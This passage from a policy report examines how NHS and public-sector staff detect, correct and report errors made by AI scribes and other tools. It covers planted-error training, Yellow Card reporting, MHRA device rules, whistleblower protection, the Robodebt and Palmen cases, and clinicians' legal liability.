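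This suggests that a useful course would spend less time on how language models work and more on the errors made by the tool staff will use. A hospital could give new users 20 AI scribe drafts, some with invented examinations or missing allergies, and show them afterwards which errors they missed. The hospital would also learn how well each person caught errors, which a quiz about AI could not measure.

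### Time, workload and planted errors

Time pressure can make people rely on AI more or less. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study gave the AI estimate slightly more weight when they had ten seconds per image. But *SimClinician* (2025), a paper on psychologists working with AI, cites research in which physicians under a heavy mental load were more likely to reject an algorithm's advice, sometimes to the patient's detriment. A hurried doctor may do whatever takes less thought, which could mean ignoring the tool if she already has a diagnosis in mind.

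More time lets staff check carefully but, as Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters suggests, doesn't ensure that they do. The maze experiments suggest that rewards can get people to check, but an employer would have to reward accuracy, as the researchers did. Rewarding staff for every output they overruled would encourage them to overrule good ones.

Rare errors are hard to catch even for people who have time. A long run of correct outputs lowers their guard, and experiments on visual search suggest that rarity itself also makes targets easier to miss. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. In later experiments by the same group, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep searching properly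 once targets became rare again. Airports use a similar method. Their scanners add pictures of fictitious weapons to the images of real bags, then show the screener whether she spotted them.

An employer could do the same with AI outputs. If a GP signs 30 AI scribe drafts a day and 1 in 100 contains a planted error, she will see one about every three working days. The system would have to remove any error she missed before the note reached the record, since a false statement about an allergy could kill someone. The visual-search experiments did not involve AI advice, and regular tests might make staff suspicious of good drafts. But the planted errors would at least show the employer how many mistakes people miss.

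### The UK government's toolkit

The hidden-risks toolkit from Government Communications treats missed errors as a problem for the organisation. It recommends a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines a harm that a new AI tool could cause and works backwards to the ordinary decisions that would lead to it.

The toolkit sorts the risks into six groups:

- staff using inaccurate or mediocre outputs
- staff using a tool for tasks it does badly
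- emotional reactions to AI, such as fear for one's job
- disruption to the way people work
- breaches of ethical standards or the law
- loss of human contact, or too much faith in technical solutions

For each group, the toolkit lists questions to ask before the launch. For the first group, for example, a manager should ask whether staff know the subject well enough to judge an output and whether deadlines will stop them from checking. According to the toolkit, disclaimers may not work well, because they resemble the "may contain nuts" labels that people with allergies overlook. Training should instead tell staff what to do about a risk in a particular task.

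The team behind Assist, the government's AI tool for communicators, applied the method to its own product. It listed more than 100 possible risks, reduced them to 33 priorities and made one person responsible for each group. When the toolkit came out in June 2025, the team was still discussing the risks at a 45-minute meeting every fortnight. Its measures included mandatory training, ready-made prompts and briefings for senior leaders.

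The team says it tested these measures and changed them in response, but the toolkit does not report whether users caught more wrong outputs as a result. The data it mentions, such as login rates and attitude surveys, are better at showing whether people use Assist than whether they check its output. Even without evidence that its measures work, the toolkit is a reasonable guide for planning, because its advice is consistent with much of the research and its questions take little effort to ask.

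### Which remedies have the best support?

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence supports using them to catch wrong outputs, from strongest to weakest.

| Remedy | Evidence | Who can adopt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking before seeing the output | Large gain on wrong outputs among lay people; unclear for clinicians | The individual, if the tool allows it |
| Outputs that are quick to verify | Less over-reliance in maze experiments | The maker |
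| Hiding doubtful outputs | Less unnecessary treatment by clinicians, but no fewer missed illnesses than when they saw bad predictions | The maker |
| Practice on a tool's failures | More checking in one small experiment | The employer |
| Planted errors in daily work | Indirect, from visual searches without AI | The employer and the maker |
| More time | Mixed effects of time pressure | The employer |
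| General AI courses and warnings | Trained doctors still followed wrong advice | The employer |
| Confidence figures | No gain over explanations among lay people | The maker |
| Heatmaps | No significant gain for clinicians given biased predictions | The maker |

The order of the middle rows is debatable because the experiments differ so much. Nearly all of them used written cases, puzzles or simulations. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that such studies should be more realistic, because measures such as trust and reliance miss much of what determines whether AI is useful to a clinician.

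Individuals can apply only the top remedy themselves, and only with some tools. A radiologist can read a scan before she opens the AI result, unless the software marks the image from the start. A GP using an AI scribe cannot do the same without writing the note herself. A quick way to compare each sentence with the recording would help her most, and her employer could ask for this before buying the tool.

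## How is a concern raised, and does anyone act on it?

Suppose a GP finds the words "allergic to penicillin" in an AI scribe's draft before signing it. The patient came in with a cough and never mentioned an allergy. She can protect him by deleting the line, which takes two seconds, but getting someone to investigate the scribe takes much longer and involves people whose jobs she may never have heard of.

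A false penicillin allergy in a patient's record is worth correcting, because doctors who see it avoid penicillin, and the alternatives can be worse for the patient. In 2018 Kimberly Blumenthal and colleagues reported in the BMJ that British patients with a recorded penicillin allergy were 69 per cent more likely than similar patients to get MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. The use of alternative antibiotics explained part of the difference.

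### Correcting the record and keeping the evidence

The GP should first ask the patient whether he is allergic and check his file. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) explains that some scribes draw on the patient's existing record as well as the conversation. An allergy that nobody mentioned may therefore still be real. If he has no allergy and the file lists none, the output is false and she should remove it.

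Correcting an error takes more work if she has already signed the note. NHS England tells organisations to correct any other records that the wrong information has reached, and allergies are shared more widely than most entries. An allergy passes from the GP's system to the Summary Care Record, which hospitals and pharmacies can read. It may also be in a referral letter, in which case she would have to tell whoever received it.

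Before editing the draft, she should save a copy of what the scribe wrote. The recording and the transcript are more useful, because they help locate the fault. If there is no allergy in the transcript, the scribe added it when generating the summary. If "penicillin" is in the transcript but the patient said something else, the speech recognition got the word wrong. If he was talking about his daughter's allergy, the scribe attached it to the wrong person. The supplier would probably need a different fix for each fault.

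NHS England lets organisations keep recordings and transcripts after a clinician has signed the summary if they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. An invented allergy seems a clear case of such a need. But NHS England's suggested wording for telling patients about the scribe includes a promise to delete the recording once the clinician has checked the notes. A GP who has made this promise should ask her practice's information governance lead before keeping the recording, and tell the patient why she wants it. She should not copy the file to her own phone. The practice could avoid the problem by mentioning safety checks in the wording from the start.

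A patient who disputes what the record says about him can also ask the practice to restrict its use of his data, and the practice must then not delete anything until it has considered his request. A request for a copy of his data also pauses deletion. Neither right helps if the scribe automatically deleted the recording an hour after the appointment.

The GP should then write down the product, its version, the date and time, and any template she used. Suppliers update these tools often, and if the screen doesn't show a version number, the supplier may be able to work it out from the date and time. She should also note the circumstances of the consultation. Pplware's *IA que transcreve consultas médicas está a trocar nomes de medicamentos*, a Portuguese account of a Guardian report, cites a researcher at Uppsala University who says that errors are more common when several people are in the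 room, the patient has a complicated history, or English is not the patient's first language.

All of this fits in a few lines: "Draft note, 2 October, 10.20, listed a penicillin allergy. Patient says he has none, and there is none on file or in the transcript. His wife was present. Corrected before signing. Draft and recording kept."

### Who needs to know

The GP can correct her own notes, but she usually cannot change the scribe. Her clinical lead can warn colleagues to check the allergy line, ask whether anyone else has seen the same error, and switch off a feature or the whole tool. If a second doctor has found an invented allergy that week, the lead should probably not wait for the supplier's explanation before acting.

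The GP should also file a report on the practice's incident system, even though she caught the error in time. In England, local systems pass reports to the Learn from Patient Safety Events service, a national collection that the NHS uses to find risks common to many organisations. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, asks boards to make sure staff know how to report incidents involving scribes.

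The clinical safety officer is responsible for assessing what could go wrong with a digital tool. An organisation that adopts a scribe must keep a hazard log, which lists how the tool could harm patients and the measures meant to prevent that harm. The log probably already includes "adds false information", with "clinician reviews the draft" as the safeguard. The officer must then check whether the safeguard works, for example by comparing 50 signed notes with their recordings. Version 2 of NHS England's scribe guidance, which a third version replaced in July 2026, told organisations to collect and analyse their own monitoring data separately from the manufacturer's. The supplier must also keep a safety case for its product, which the officer can ask to see.

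A small practice may have nobody with much experience of this work. Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*, a trade-press report from 2025, says that GP practices had been advised to appoint a clinical safety officer with two days' training, amid confusion over the national guidance. Two days may be enough to learn how to keep a hazard log, but it is little preparation for challenging a software company about its language model. Practices can ask their integrated care board, the NHS body that plans local services, for help.

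A report from one practice can matter to others across a region. The NHS in the Midlands has bought a single AI scribe for all of the region's 1,239 GP practices and 15 of its trusts, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals*. If the software tends to invent allergies, they all have the problem, but the others will learn about it only if somebody passes the report on.

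Experience with older software suggests that this often doesn't happen. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients in England without assigning blame. HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* found that lessons about electronic prescribing systems often spread through informal networks, so they might not reach every hospital. Many trusts also lacked the staff and skills to assess the risks properly. Hospitals have used prescribing systems for years, so it would be surprising if the NHS were already better at sharing lessons about AI scribes.

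### The same concern in a council or government department

Suppose a housing officer's AI scribe adds that a tenant is behind with the rent, when neither of them mentioned it and the tenant owes nothing. The officer can correct the note, keep the draft and write down the details, as the GP did. After that, it is less clear how she should raise the concern.

| What needs doing | In the NHS | In a council or department |
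| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the record | The clinician who signs it | The officer responsible for the case |
| Decide whether to keep the recording | Information governance lead | Data protection officer |
| Warn colleagues or suspend the tool | Clinical lead | Manager of the service |
| Assess the risk and press the supplier | Clinical safety officer | The team that owns the tool |
| Share the lesson | Local incident system and national service | A local log, if there is one |
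| Tell an outside body | MHRA, through a Yellow Card | Information Commissioner's Office, if personal data is involved |

The data protection officer, whom every public authority must have, is a useful person to tell. Invented arrears are inaccurate personal data, so the error falls within her remit. She can also ask whether the scribe has made the same error in other tenants' records.

If a council's managers ignore a problem that could make its decisions unlawful, an officer can take it to the monitoring officer, a senior official who must by law report likely unlawfulness or maladministration to the council. The complaint routes in the Civil Service Code deal with people's conduct, so they are little help to a civil servant with a faulty AI scribe. Councils and departments have no equivalent of the Yellow Card, so a council in Kent that finds a fault has no obvious way to warn one in Cumbria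 that uses the same product.

The tenant can complain to the council and then to an ombudsman, who can investigate how the council treated him. He can complain only if he knows about the error, which is a good reason for the officer to tell him.

### When a scribe is not a medical device

Pulse reported that in 2025 the MHRA urged GPs to report all suspected inaccuracies in AI tools through its Yellow Card scheme, and recommended that they use only tools registered as medical devices. The MHRA's definition of an adverse incident covers an event that caused or almost caused an injury, or that affected someone's treatment or diagnosis. A false penicillin allergy that the GP caught just before signing would arguably count.

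On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published its guidance on which AI scribes are medical devices, and many are not. The MHRA decides by the product's intended purpose, which it judges from the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and advertising. A scribe is not a device if it only transcribes or summarises the consultation, drafts letters, or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review. One that suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests by itself, is a device.

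In one of the MHRA's examples, two scribes do exactly the same thing, but only one is a medical device, because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A disclaimer does not exempt a manufacturer from the rules if its sales material makes medical claims.

The MHRA calls hallucination a well-known hazard of generative AI, but says that unintended outputs do not by themselves give a product a new purpose. An AI scribe sold to summarise consultations therefore remains an administrative tool in law even when it invents a medical fact, such as an allergy.

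The guidance also reversed NHS England's advice to staff. Version 2 of that advice said that a scribe using generative AI to summarise would probably qualify as a device, and that suppliers needed at least a Class I registration, the lowest category, to join the national list. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that summarising involves judging what is important, so summarising tools influence clinical decisions whatever their makers intend. It also expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts. BMJ's *AI scribes* reports similar dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who say the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess.

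The MHRA can reasonably reply that a dictaphone is not a medical device either, and that a clinician is supposed to read every draft. Patients may also have lost less protection than the critics imply, because only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body.

The critics have a stronger case on what happens after an error. If an incident with a medical device meets the legal reporting criteria, the manufacturer must investigate and send the MHRA a formal response, which it shares with whoever reported the problem. The MHRA can then publish safety information or issue a National Patient Safety Alert. Those duties presumably do not apply to a scribe that is not a medical device. The GP would then depend on whatever her practice's contract says about fixing errors, and on the supplier's goodwill.

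The GP should send a Yellow Card about the penicillin if the scribe is a registered device or offers clinical suggestions. If she can't tell, it still makes sense to send one, since a GP with ten minutes between patients should not have to settle a question of device law first. The product may also have become a device through features added since the practice bought it. The MHRA's reporting site accepts reports from anyone about medical devices, including software, apps and AI. A Yellow Card does not replace the local incident report, which covers the scribe whatever its legal status.

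The same uncertainty affects her professional duty, because paragraph 73 of the GMC's code is about medical devices. The GMC's general guidance on raising safety concerns is not specific to them. The route for reporting device incidents also varies within the UK. According to MHRA's *Software and artificial intelligence (AI) as a medical device*, professionals in England and Wales use the Yellow Card scheme, while those in Scotland and Northern Ireland report to their own national bodies and local systems.

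### Five Yellow Cards in a year

Few people have used the scheme to report problems with scribes. When Pulse asked in 2025, the MHRA searched its database and found no such reports. In the 12 months to the beginning of May 2026 it received five, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026), a charity that summarised an HSJ investigation. The reports concerned incorrect information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent.

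Experts told HSJ they would have expected more than five Yellow Cards, given how widely GPs already use scribes. By a rough calculation, even if all five had been about wrong drug names, they would have covered only 1 per cent of the 500 such errors a year in the earlier example of a scribe that seldom gets a name wrong.

Hugh Harvey, the founder of the consultancy Hardian Health, told HSJ that people underuse the Yellow Card scheme because they don't know about it and because reporting is a nuisance. To test the second point, HSJ searched the scheme's website for all 23 suppliers on the national list of scribes and found only three. The MHRA said that people could fill in a separate form for the other 20, then added them to the site after HSJ asked about them.

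Some doctors also see no reason to report. One GP commented under Pulse's article that he wouldn't report himself for a mistake he noticed in the first draft of his own notes, and asked why AI should be different. The best reason to report is that an AI scribe may repeat its error in other practices, where the next doctor may miss it. But he is right that not every misspelling needs a Yellow Card. A practice could ask staff to report any false entry that could have changed someone's treatment, such as an allergy, a drug, a dose or a diagnosis, and keep a tally of the rest.

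The count of five leaves out concerns staff raised only with managers, suppliers or local incident systems, so it is not the total number of reports, let alone errors. The count may also fall without scribes becoming any safer, because staff who read the July guidance may decide that their scribe isn't a device and that the scheme doesn't apply to them.

HSSIB has similar doubts about the figures that reach national bodies. In August 2026 it opened an investigation into AI scribes in hospitals. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that hospitals are adopting the scribes faster while the risks remain poorly understood, and that most national work has focused on efficiency. HSSIB also saw signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents are too immature to give confidence that anyone is spotting new risks. The National Commission has since recommended improving the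 Yellow Card scheme.

HSSIB will look at how scribes have harmed or could harm patients, and who locally and nationally believes they are accountable for safety. It expects to report in summer 2027. The investigation focuses on adults in acute hospitals, so it may cover little of general practice, where scribes are already common. Staff who have seen a problem can contact the investigators directly. The law restricts what HSSIB can disclose of the evidence it gathers, which may reassure staff who are reluctant to record their own mistakes on the hospital's system.

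### What doctors do when they disagree with AI

The GMC commissioned interviews with doctors partly to find out what they do when they disagree with an AI output. Researchers spoke to 17 doctors between August and October 2024, according to its report *Understanding doctors’ experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK*. All had taken part in an earlier survey by the Alan Turing Institute, in which 29 per cent of nearly 1,000 doctors said they had used AI in the previous year.

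Many of the 17 doctors said they were confident about overriding AI if necessary and that they remained responsible for the patient, according to the GMC's February 2025 announcement of the findings, *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*. Some distrusted the accuracy of diagnostic tools and spent extra time checking the results. The announcement describes doctors overriding the software but does not mention any who reported it.

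That fits the low number of Yellow Cards. A doctor who sees AI as an assistant, and herself as the person who decides, may feel that ignoring a wrong output is enough, and for her own patient it is. Seventeen AI users are too few to show how common this attitude is, and confidence in an interview is weak evidence of what people do in a clinic.

Some of the doctors interviewed did not know whether the software they used counted as AI. Doctors who thought a tool was an ordinary part of the records system could hardly follow advice to report AI errors. Asking staff to report any software that puts false information in the record would avoid this problem.

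### Protection for people who speak up

A GP who spots an allergy that an AI scribe invented has little to fear from reporting it. Reporting is harder for a nurse whose trust has spent two years and a lot of money on the scribe she is complaining about, or for a doctor who signed the false note.

Whistleblowing law mainly helps the nurse. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers in Great Britain who disclose information about certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including danger to anyone's health or safety. She doesn't have to be right, but she must reasonably believe that the information tends to show such a danger and that disclosing it is in the public interest. A report that a scribe is recording allergies that patients don't have would normally qualify, even if she made it only to her employer. If the trust dismissed her or treated her badly for making the report,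 she could take it to an employment tribunal, where compensation has no upper limit.

The conditions are stricter if she raises the concern outside the organisation. She can go to an official body listed in law for this purpose, such as the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, but she must also reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true. Going to a newspaper carries much more legal risk, especially if she hands over a patient's recording.

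The Act has two serious limits. It gives her a claim only after her employer has punished her, and she may have to pursue that claim for months, perhaps without a job. It also does not require the employer to investigate the scribe, so a trust could treat her impeccably and still do nothing about her concern.

The law forbids an employer to punish the doctor for reporting the false note, but the employer can still ask why she signed it. In practice, such questions may be hard to separate from punishment for reporting, and she may well decide to correct the record quietly.

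NHS staff who are nervous about going to a manager can speak to a Freedom to Speak Up guardian. Trusts began appointing guardians after Sir Robert Francis's 2015 review found that many staff who raised concerns had suffered for it. A guardian can advise the nurse, pass on her concern without giving her name, and chase a reply, but does not investigate the scribe. In July 2025 Penny Dash's review of patient safety bodies recommended keeping the guardians in NHS organisations but abolishing the separate role of the National Guardian, whose office trained and supported them. The government accepted this. Local guardians work for the organisations that staff are complaining about, and losing an independent national office could make it harder for them to press a reluctant chief executive.

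The Professional Standards Authority (2026) argued in its February evidence to the National Commission that health professionals need to feel safe to report AI errors, and it called no-fault reporting "essential". It said professionals should be assured that nobody will unreasonably question their practice because they raised a problem. It also said that when someone has used AI responsibly and something still goes wrong, the response should be to learn from it.

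The proposal protects a professional only if she worked within her competence, followed her regulator's ethical and professional standards, and used the tool for its intended purpose. These conditions are understandable, since no regulator could promise immunity to a doctor who signed 200 notes unread. But they mainly help people who have little need of protection. The GP who caught the allergy error clearly meets them, while the doctor who signed the note may not, because her regulator expects her to check it. Yet her report is more valuable than the GP's, because it shows that an error got past the safeguard.

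Unauthorised use is an even harder case. If the West Midlands Police employee who searched with Copilot broke the rules by doing so, the conditions would exclude someone like him, and he had the strongest reason to keep quiet. In American aviation, a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it to a NASA-run scheme within ten days, provided there was no crime or accident. A hospital could make a similar promise to staff who promptly report honest mistakes with AI, and still discipline anyone who hid a mistake or kept making them.

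The Professional Standards Authority also wants reports about AI devices to distinguish faults in the product from problems in its use, such as poor training or a misunderstood output. Investigators need that distinction because new software will not fix a training problem. But a form that asks the reporter whether she misused the tool will not feel like no-fault reporting. It would be better to ask her only what happened and let the clinical safety officer work out the cause.

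### Robodebt and the Palmen memo

Easier forms and better protection would produce more reports but would not make anyone act on them, as two scandals in public benefits show. Neither scandal involved generative AI.

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used simple automated rules to find people who had received too much benefit. It compared the income they had reported each fortnight with the tax office's annual figure. If the two did not match and the person supplied no other evidence, it often spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six. Her tax record would show A$26,000. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so she would seem to have been earning while she was claiming. The scheme would then demand that she repay money she did not owe.

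In 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, government lawyers advised that its method of averaging income did not fit the law. In early 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department, Kathryn Campbell, to warn that the scheme was charging people debts they did not owe. The department kept relying on income averaging until November 2019, and in 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. Taylor was later a witness at the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, which reported in 2023.

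Taylor did almost everything recommended to people who raise concerns. She knew the work, described the fault accurately and reached the most senior official in the department. But ministers wanted the savings, and the Royal Commission harshly criticised how far officials had gone to please them. To agree with Taylor, the department would have had to admit that much of the money it was collecting was not owed.

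Sandra Palmen was a lawyer who advised the part of the Dutch tax authority that paid childcare benefits. In 2014, the authority stopped payments to about 300 families because it suspected the childminding agency they all used of fraud. In March 2017, Palmen wrote a memo telling her superiors that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents.

The wider scandal involved a risk-scoring algorithm, but Palmen's memo was about decisions officials had made in a fraud investigation. Her superiors did not follow her advice. An official committee did not recommend compensation for the families until late 2019, and parliament did not see the memo until autumn 2020. In December that year a parliamentary committee published its report on the scandal, *Unprecedented Injustice* (*Ongekend onrecht*), and the government resigned the following month. In 2024 Palmen became the minister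 responsible for compensating the parents.

A GP practice with a faulty scribe is very different from either case, and most clinical leads would be glad to hear about an invented allergy. But a practice could face a milder version of the same pressure if it has used the time the scribe saves to book extra patients, because suspending the scribe would then mean cancelling appointments. When the GP raises her concern, she should therefore ask in writing who will decide what to do about it and by what date, so that she knows when to take it to somebody else.

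## Where does the individual's responsibility end?

A GP who corrects an allergy that an AI scribe invented, reports the problem and asks who will deal with it has done nearly everything one person can do. If the errors continue, the people who could change the scribe or switch it off are mainly at fault. It is fair to hold a professional responsible for errors she could have noticed with the time, information and training she had, and for telling someone about them. The law in England and Wales is fairly close to this position, but a clinician can still be the easiest person to blame when software goes wrong.

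### What one person cannot see

Bias is the clearest example of a fault that a person can overlook without being careless. Suppose a tool misses 10 per cent of cancers in one group of patients and 15 per cent in another. A clinician who sees 20 patients with cancer from each group should expect it to miss two in the first group and three in the second. She could conclude nothing from one extra miss. By chance, about four in ten clinicians in her position would see at least as many misses in the first group as in the second.

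A standard formula gives the number of true cases, *n*, that someone would need from each group to detect the gap:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at the usual 5 per cent, so the test would show a gap 5 per cent of the time if none existed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. With miss rates of 0.10 and 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 cases in each group.

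If the clinician sees 20 cases per group each year, she will need 34 years, and the supplier will have replaced the tool long before then. Thirty-four clinicians with similar patients could collect as many cases in one year by pooling their records. A larger gap is easier to find, but she would still need about three years to detect the difference between miss rates of 10 and 30 per cent.

A clinician's suspicion that a tool works badly for one group is worth reporting, because it helps the hospital decide where to look. But someone with pooled data has to be responsible for monitoring bias.

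### Time, access and authority

Some errors are visible in a single case, but people still miss them when they have no chance to look. The benefits officer who has 90 seconds for each recommendation can't read a fraud file in that time, however conscientious she is.

A radiologist can't see most of what determines whether an AI tool works. She seldom knows which patients' data the developers trained it on, or whether the latest update changed how well it works. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, said in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) that performance can change once a system is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in monitoring, but a doctor who sees only her own patients would have little chance of noticing a gradual decline.

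A clinician's authority is limited too, since she can overrule a tool for one patient but usually can't withdraw it from the ward. Tom Lawton and colleagues write that she can either accept the AI's recommendation or replace it with her own decision, which the AI has probably already influenced. They worry that this takes clinicians away from what they do best, such as responding to a patient's preferences and circumstances.

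### Losing the skill to check

Using a tool may also weaken the skill a professional needs to check it. In August 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence of this in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software highlights possible growths on the screen.

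The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones.

The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the study design can't show that lost skill caused it. The researchers did not randomise the before and after periods, so the patients in each may have differed. The centres were also much busier afterwards, with 1,382 examinations in total, so the doctors may have been more rushed. When they used AI in that period, they found an adenoma in about 25 per cent of examinations, also lower than before. The AI may have made up for part of the lost skill, or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas.

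Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may still have known what to look for but got used to waiting for the AI to prompt them. A convincing replication would follow centres with and without AI over the same months, and test whether detection recovered after doctors had some practice without AI.

If the effect is real, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch a tool's errors may be making them worse at catching those errors. An individual can do little about this, since she rarely decides which of her cases come with AI. Her employer can schedule some work without the tool and monitor the results. New staff may need this most, since they may never have done the job without the tool.

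### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that buckles in a crash so that the people inside survive. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest person.

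One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant. The operators believed the valve had shut because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this meant only that the system had sent the command to close. The operators then made serious mistakes, and early accounts blamed them, though the panel had misled them.

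People in a moral crumple zone are sometimes at fault. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's known tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors brought no charges against the company.

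The case of the man wrongly invited to diabetic screening follows the same pattern on a much smaller scale. The blame fell on the member of staff who saved the uncorrected draft, without anyone having to lie. She was the last person to touch the record, and it is much easier to describe her mistake than to explain why a language model made up "Health City".

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules can produce this result before anything has gone wrong. In 2022 he published a review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. He also argued that the promise of a human check makes faulty or contentious systems look acceptable. Agencies then adopt tools they might otherwise have rejected, and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

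Green's conclusion goes a little too far. The child-welfare call workers in Allegheny County corrected wrong scores when they had their own evidence, and a GP can correct a note about a consultation she has just held. He is much more persuasive about risk scores, shortlists and other outputs whose faults appear only across many cases. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Bridges*, on facial recognition, supports him there.

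He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show with evidence that its form of human oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before going ahead. The evidence can be simple. If a hospital plants errors in a few scribe drafts and its doctors catch only a third of them, its safety case should not list "a clinician reviews every note" as an adequate safeguard.

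### Would less blame mean less checking?

The obvious objection to Elish and Green is that people check AI outputs because they are held responsible for the result. A doctor who knew that the supplier would be blamed for every drug the AI made up would have less reason to read the whole note.

In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, were less likely to miss events the aid failed to flag or to follow its wrong advice. Making people accountable for something narrower, such as their response time, did not have this benefit. An earlier study of professional pilots, by some of the same researchers, found that imposing accountability made no difference, although pilots who felt personally accountable checked the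 automation more.

So accountability can help, at least when people are judged on whether they get the answer right. A manager who judges doctors by how many notes they sign may make them less careful. And accountability helps only with errors that effort can reveal. The clinician with 20 cases in each group could not tell a 10 per cent miss rate from a 15 per cent one, even under threat of punishment.

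The British debate about doctors' liability shows the same disagreement. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, wants to stop them from automatically becoming liable for tools that others developed, supplied or installed, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. JMW, a firm that acts for injured patients, argues in *AI in the NHS* that these fears are misplaced, because the law has always adapted to new techniques and new tools should never lower the standard of care. The two positions are closer than they seem, since a doctor can owe patients a high standard of care without being liable for a defect that no reasonable doctor would have found.

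### Three kinds of responsibility

Suppose an AI image reader marks a chest scan as normal, the radiologist agrees, and a year later the patient is found to have had lung cancer at the time of the scan. Asking whether the radiologist is responsible could mean any of three things in law.

| | Professional discipline | Civil liability | Criminal liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Is she fit to practise? | Did careless treatment cause the patient harm? | Was her conduct bad enough to be a crime? |
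| Who decides | Her regulator and its tribunal | A civil court, unless the parties settle | Usually a jury |
| Proof needed | More likely than not | More likely than not | The jury must be sure |
| Who usually bears the result in the NHS | The professional | The NHS body | Whoever the court convicts |
| Possible result | Warning, conditions, suspension or loss of registration | Compensation | Fine or prison |

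A finding in one kind of proceeding does not decide the others. In 2015 a jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor in Leicester, of gross negligence manslaughter after a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock, died of sepsis. A tribunal suspended her. The General Medical Council went to court to have her struck off and won, but in 2018 the Court of Appeal restored the suspension. It held that the tribunal could consider failings around her, including a computer fault that had delayed the boy's test results.

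The radiologist's regulator would consider whether she is safe to carry on working. One missed tumour would rarely cast doubt on that, and the first complaints about AI have led to few investigations. A claim for compensation is more likely than action by the regulator.

### When is it negligent to follow a tool?

The patient would have to prove that the radiologist fell below the standard of a reasonable professional. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. *Bolitho* (1997) adds that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. Pointing to the many colleagues who also accept the tool's all-clears without looking at the scan would not help the radiologist if they have no good reason to do so.

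The courts have not yet built up a body of decisions on medical AI, but they now have detailed guidance on the existing law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales. It is not law, but it will probably influence judges, since English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* points out.

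The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that the ordinary rules of negligence apply to harms caused by AI. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, explains what this means for clinicians. A court would hear expert evidence about what a reasonable radiologist would have done with the same tool and scan, and would consider any guidance from the profession's regulator. It would count against the radiologist if she did not understand the tool well enough or failed to supervise its output.

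A radiologist could also be negligent for not using AI. If a tool is good at finding tumours and she has no logical reason not to use it, a patient whose tumour she missed might have a claim. This does not mean she must follow the tool's output. The test is what a reasonable radiologist could have understood and done at the time, and a tool's better average score does not determine that for a particular scan.

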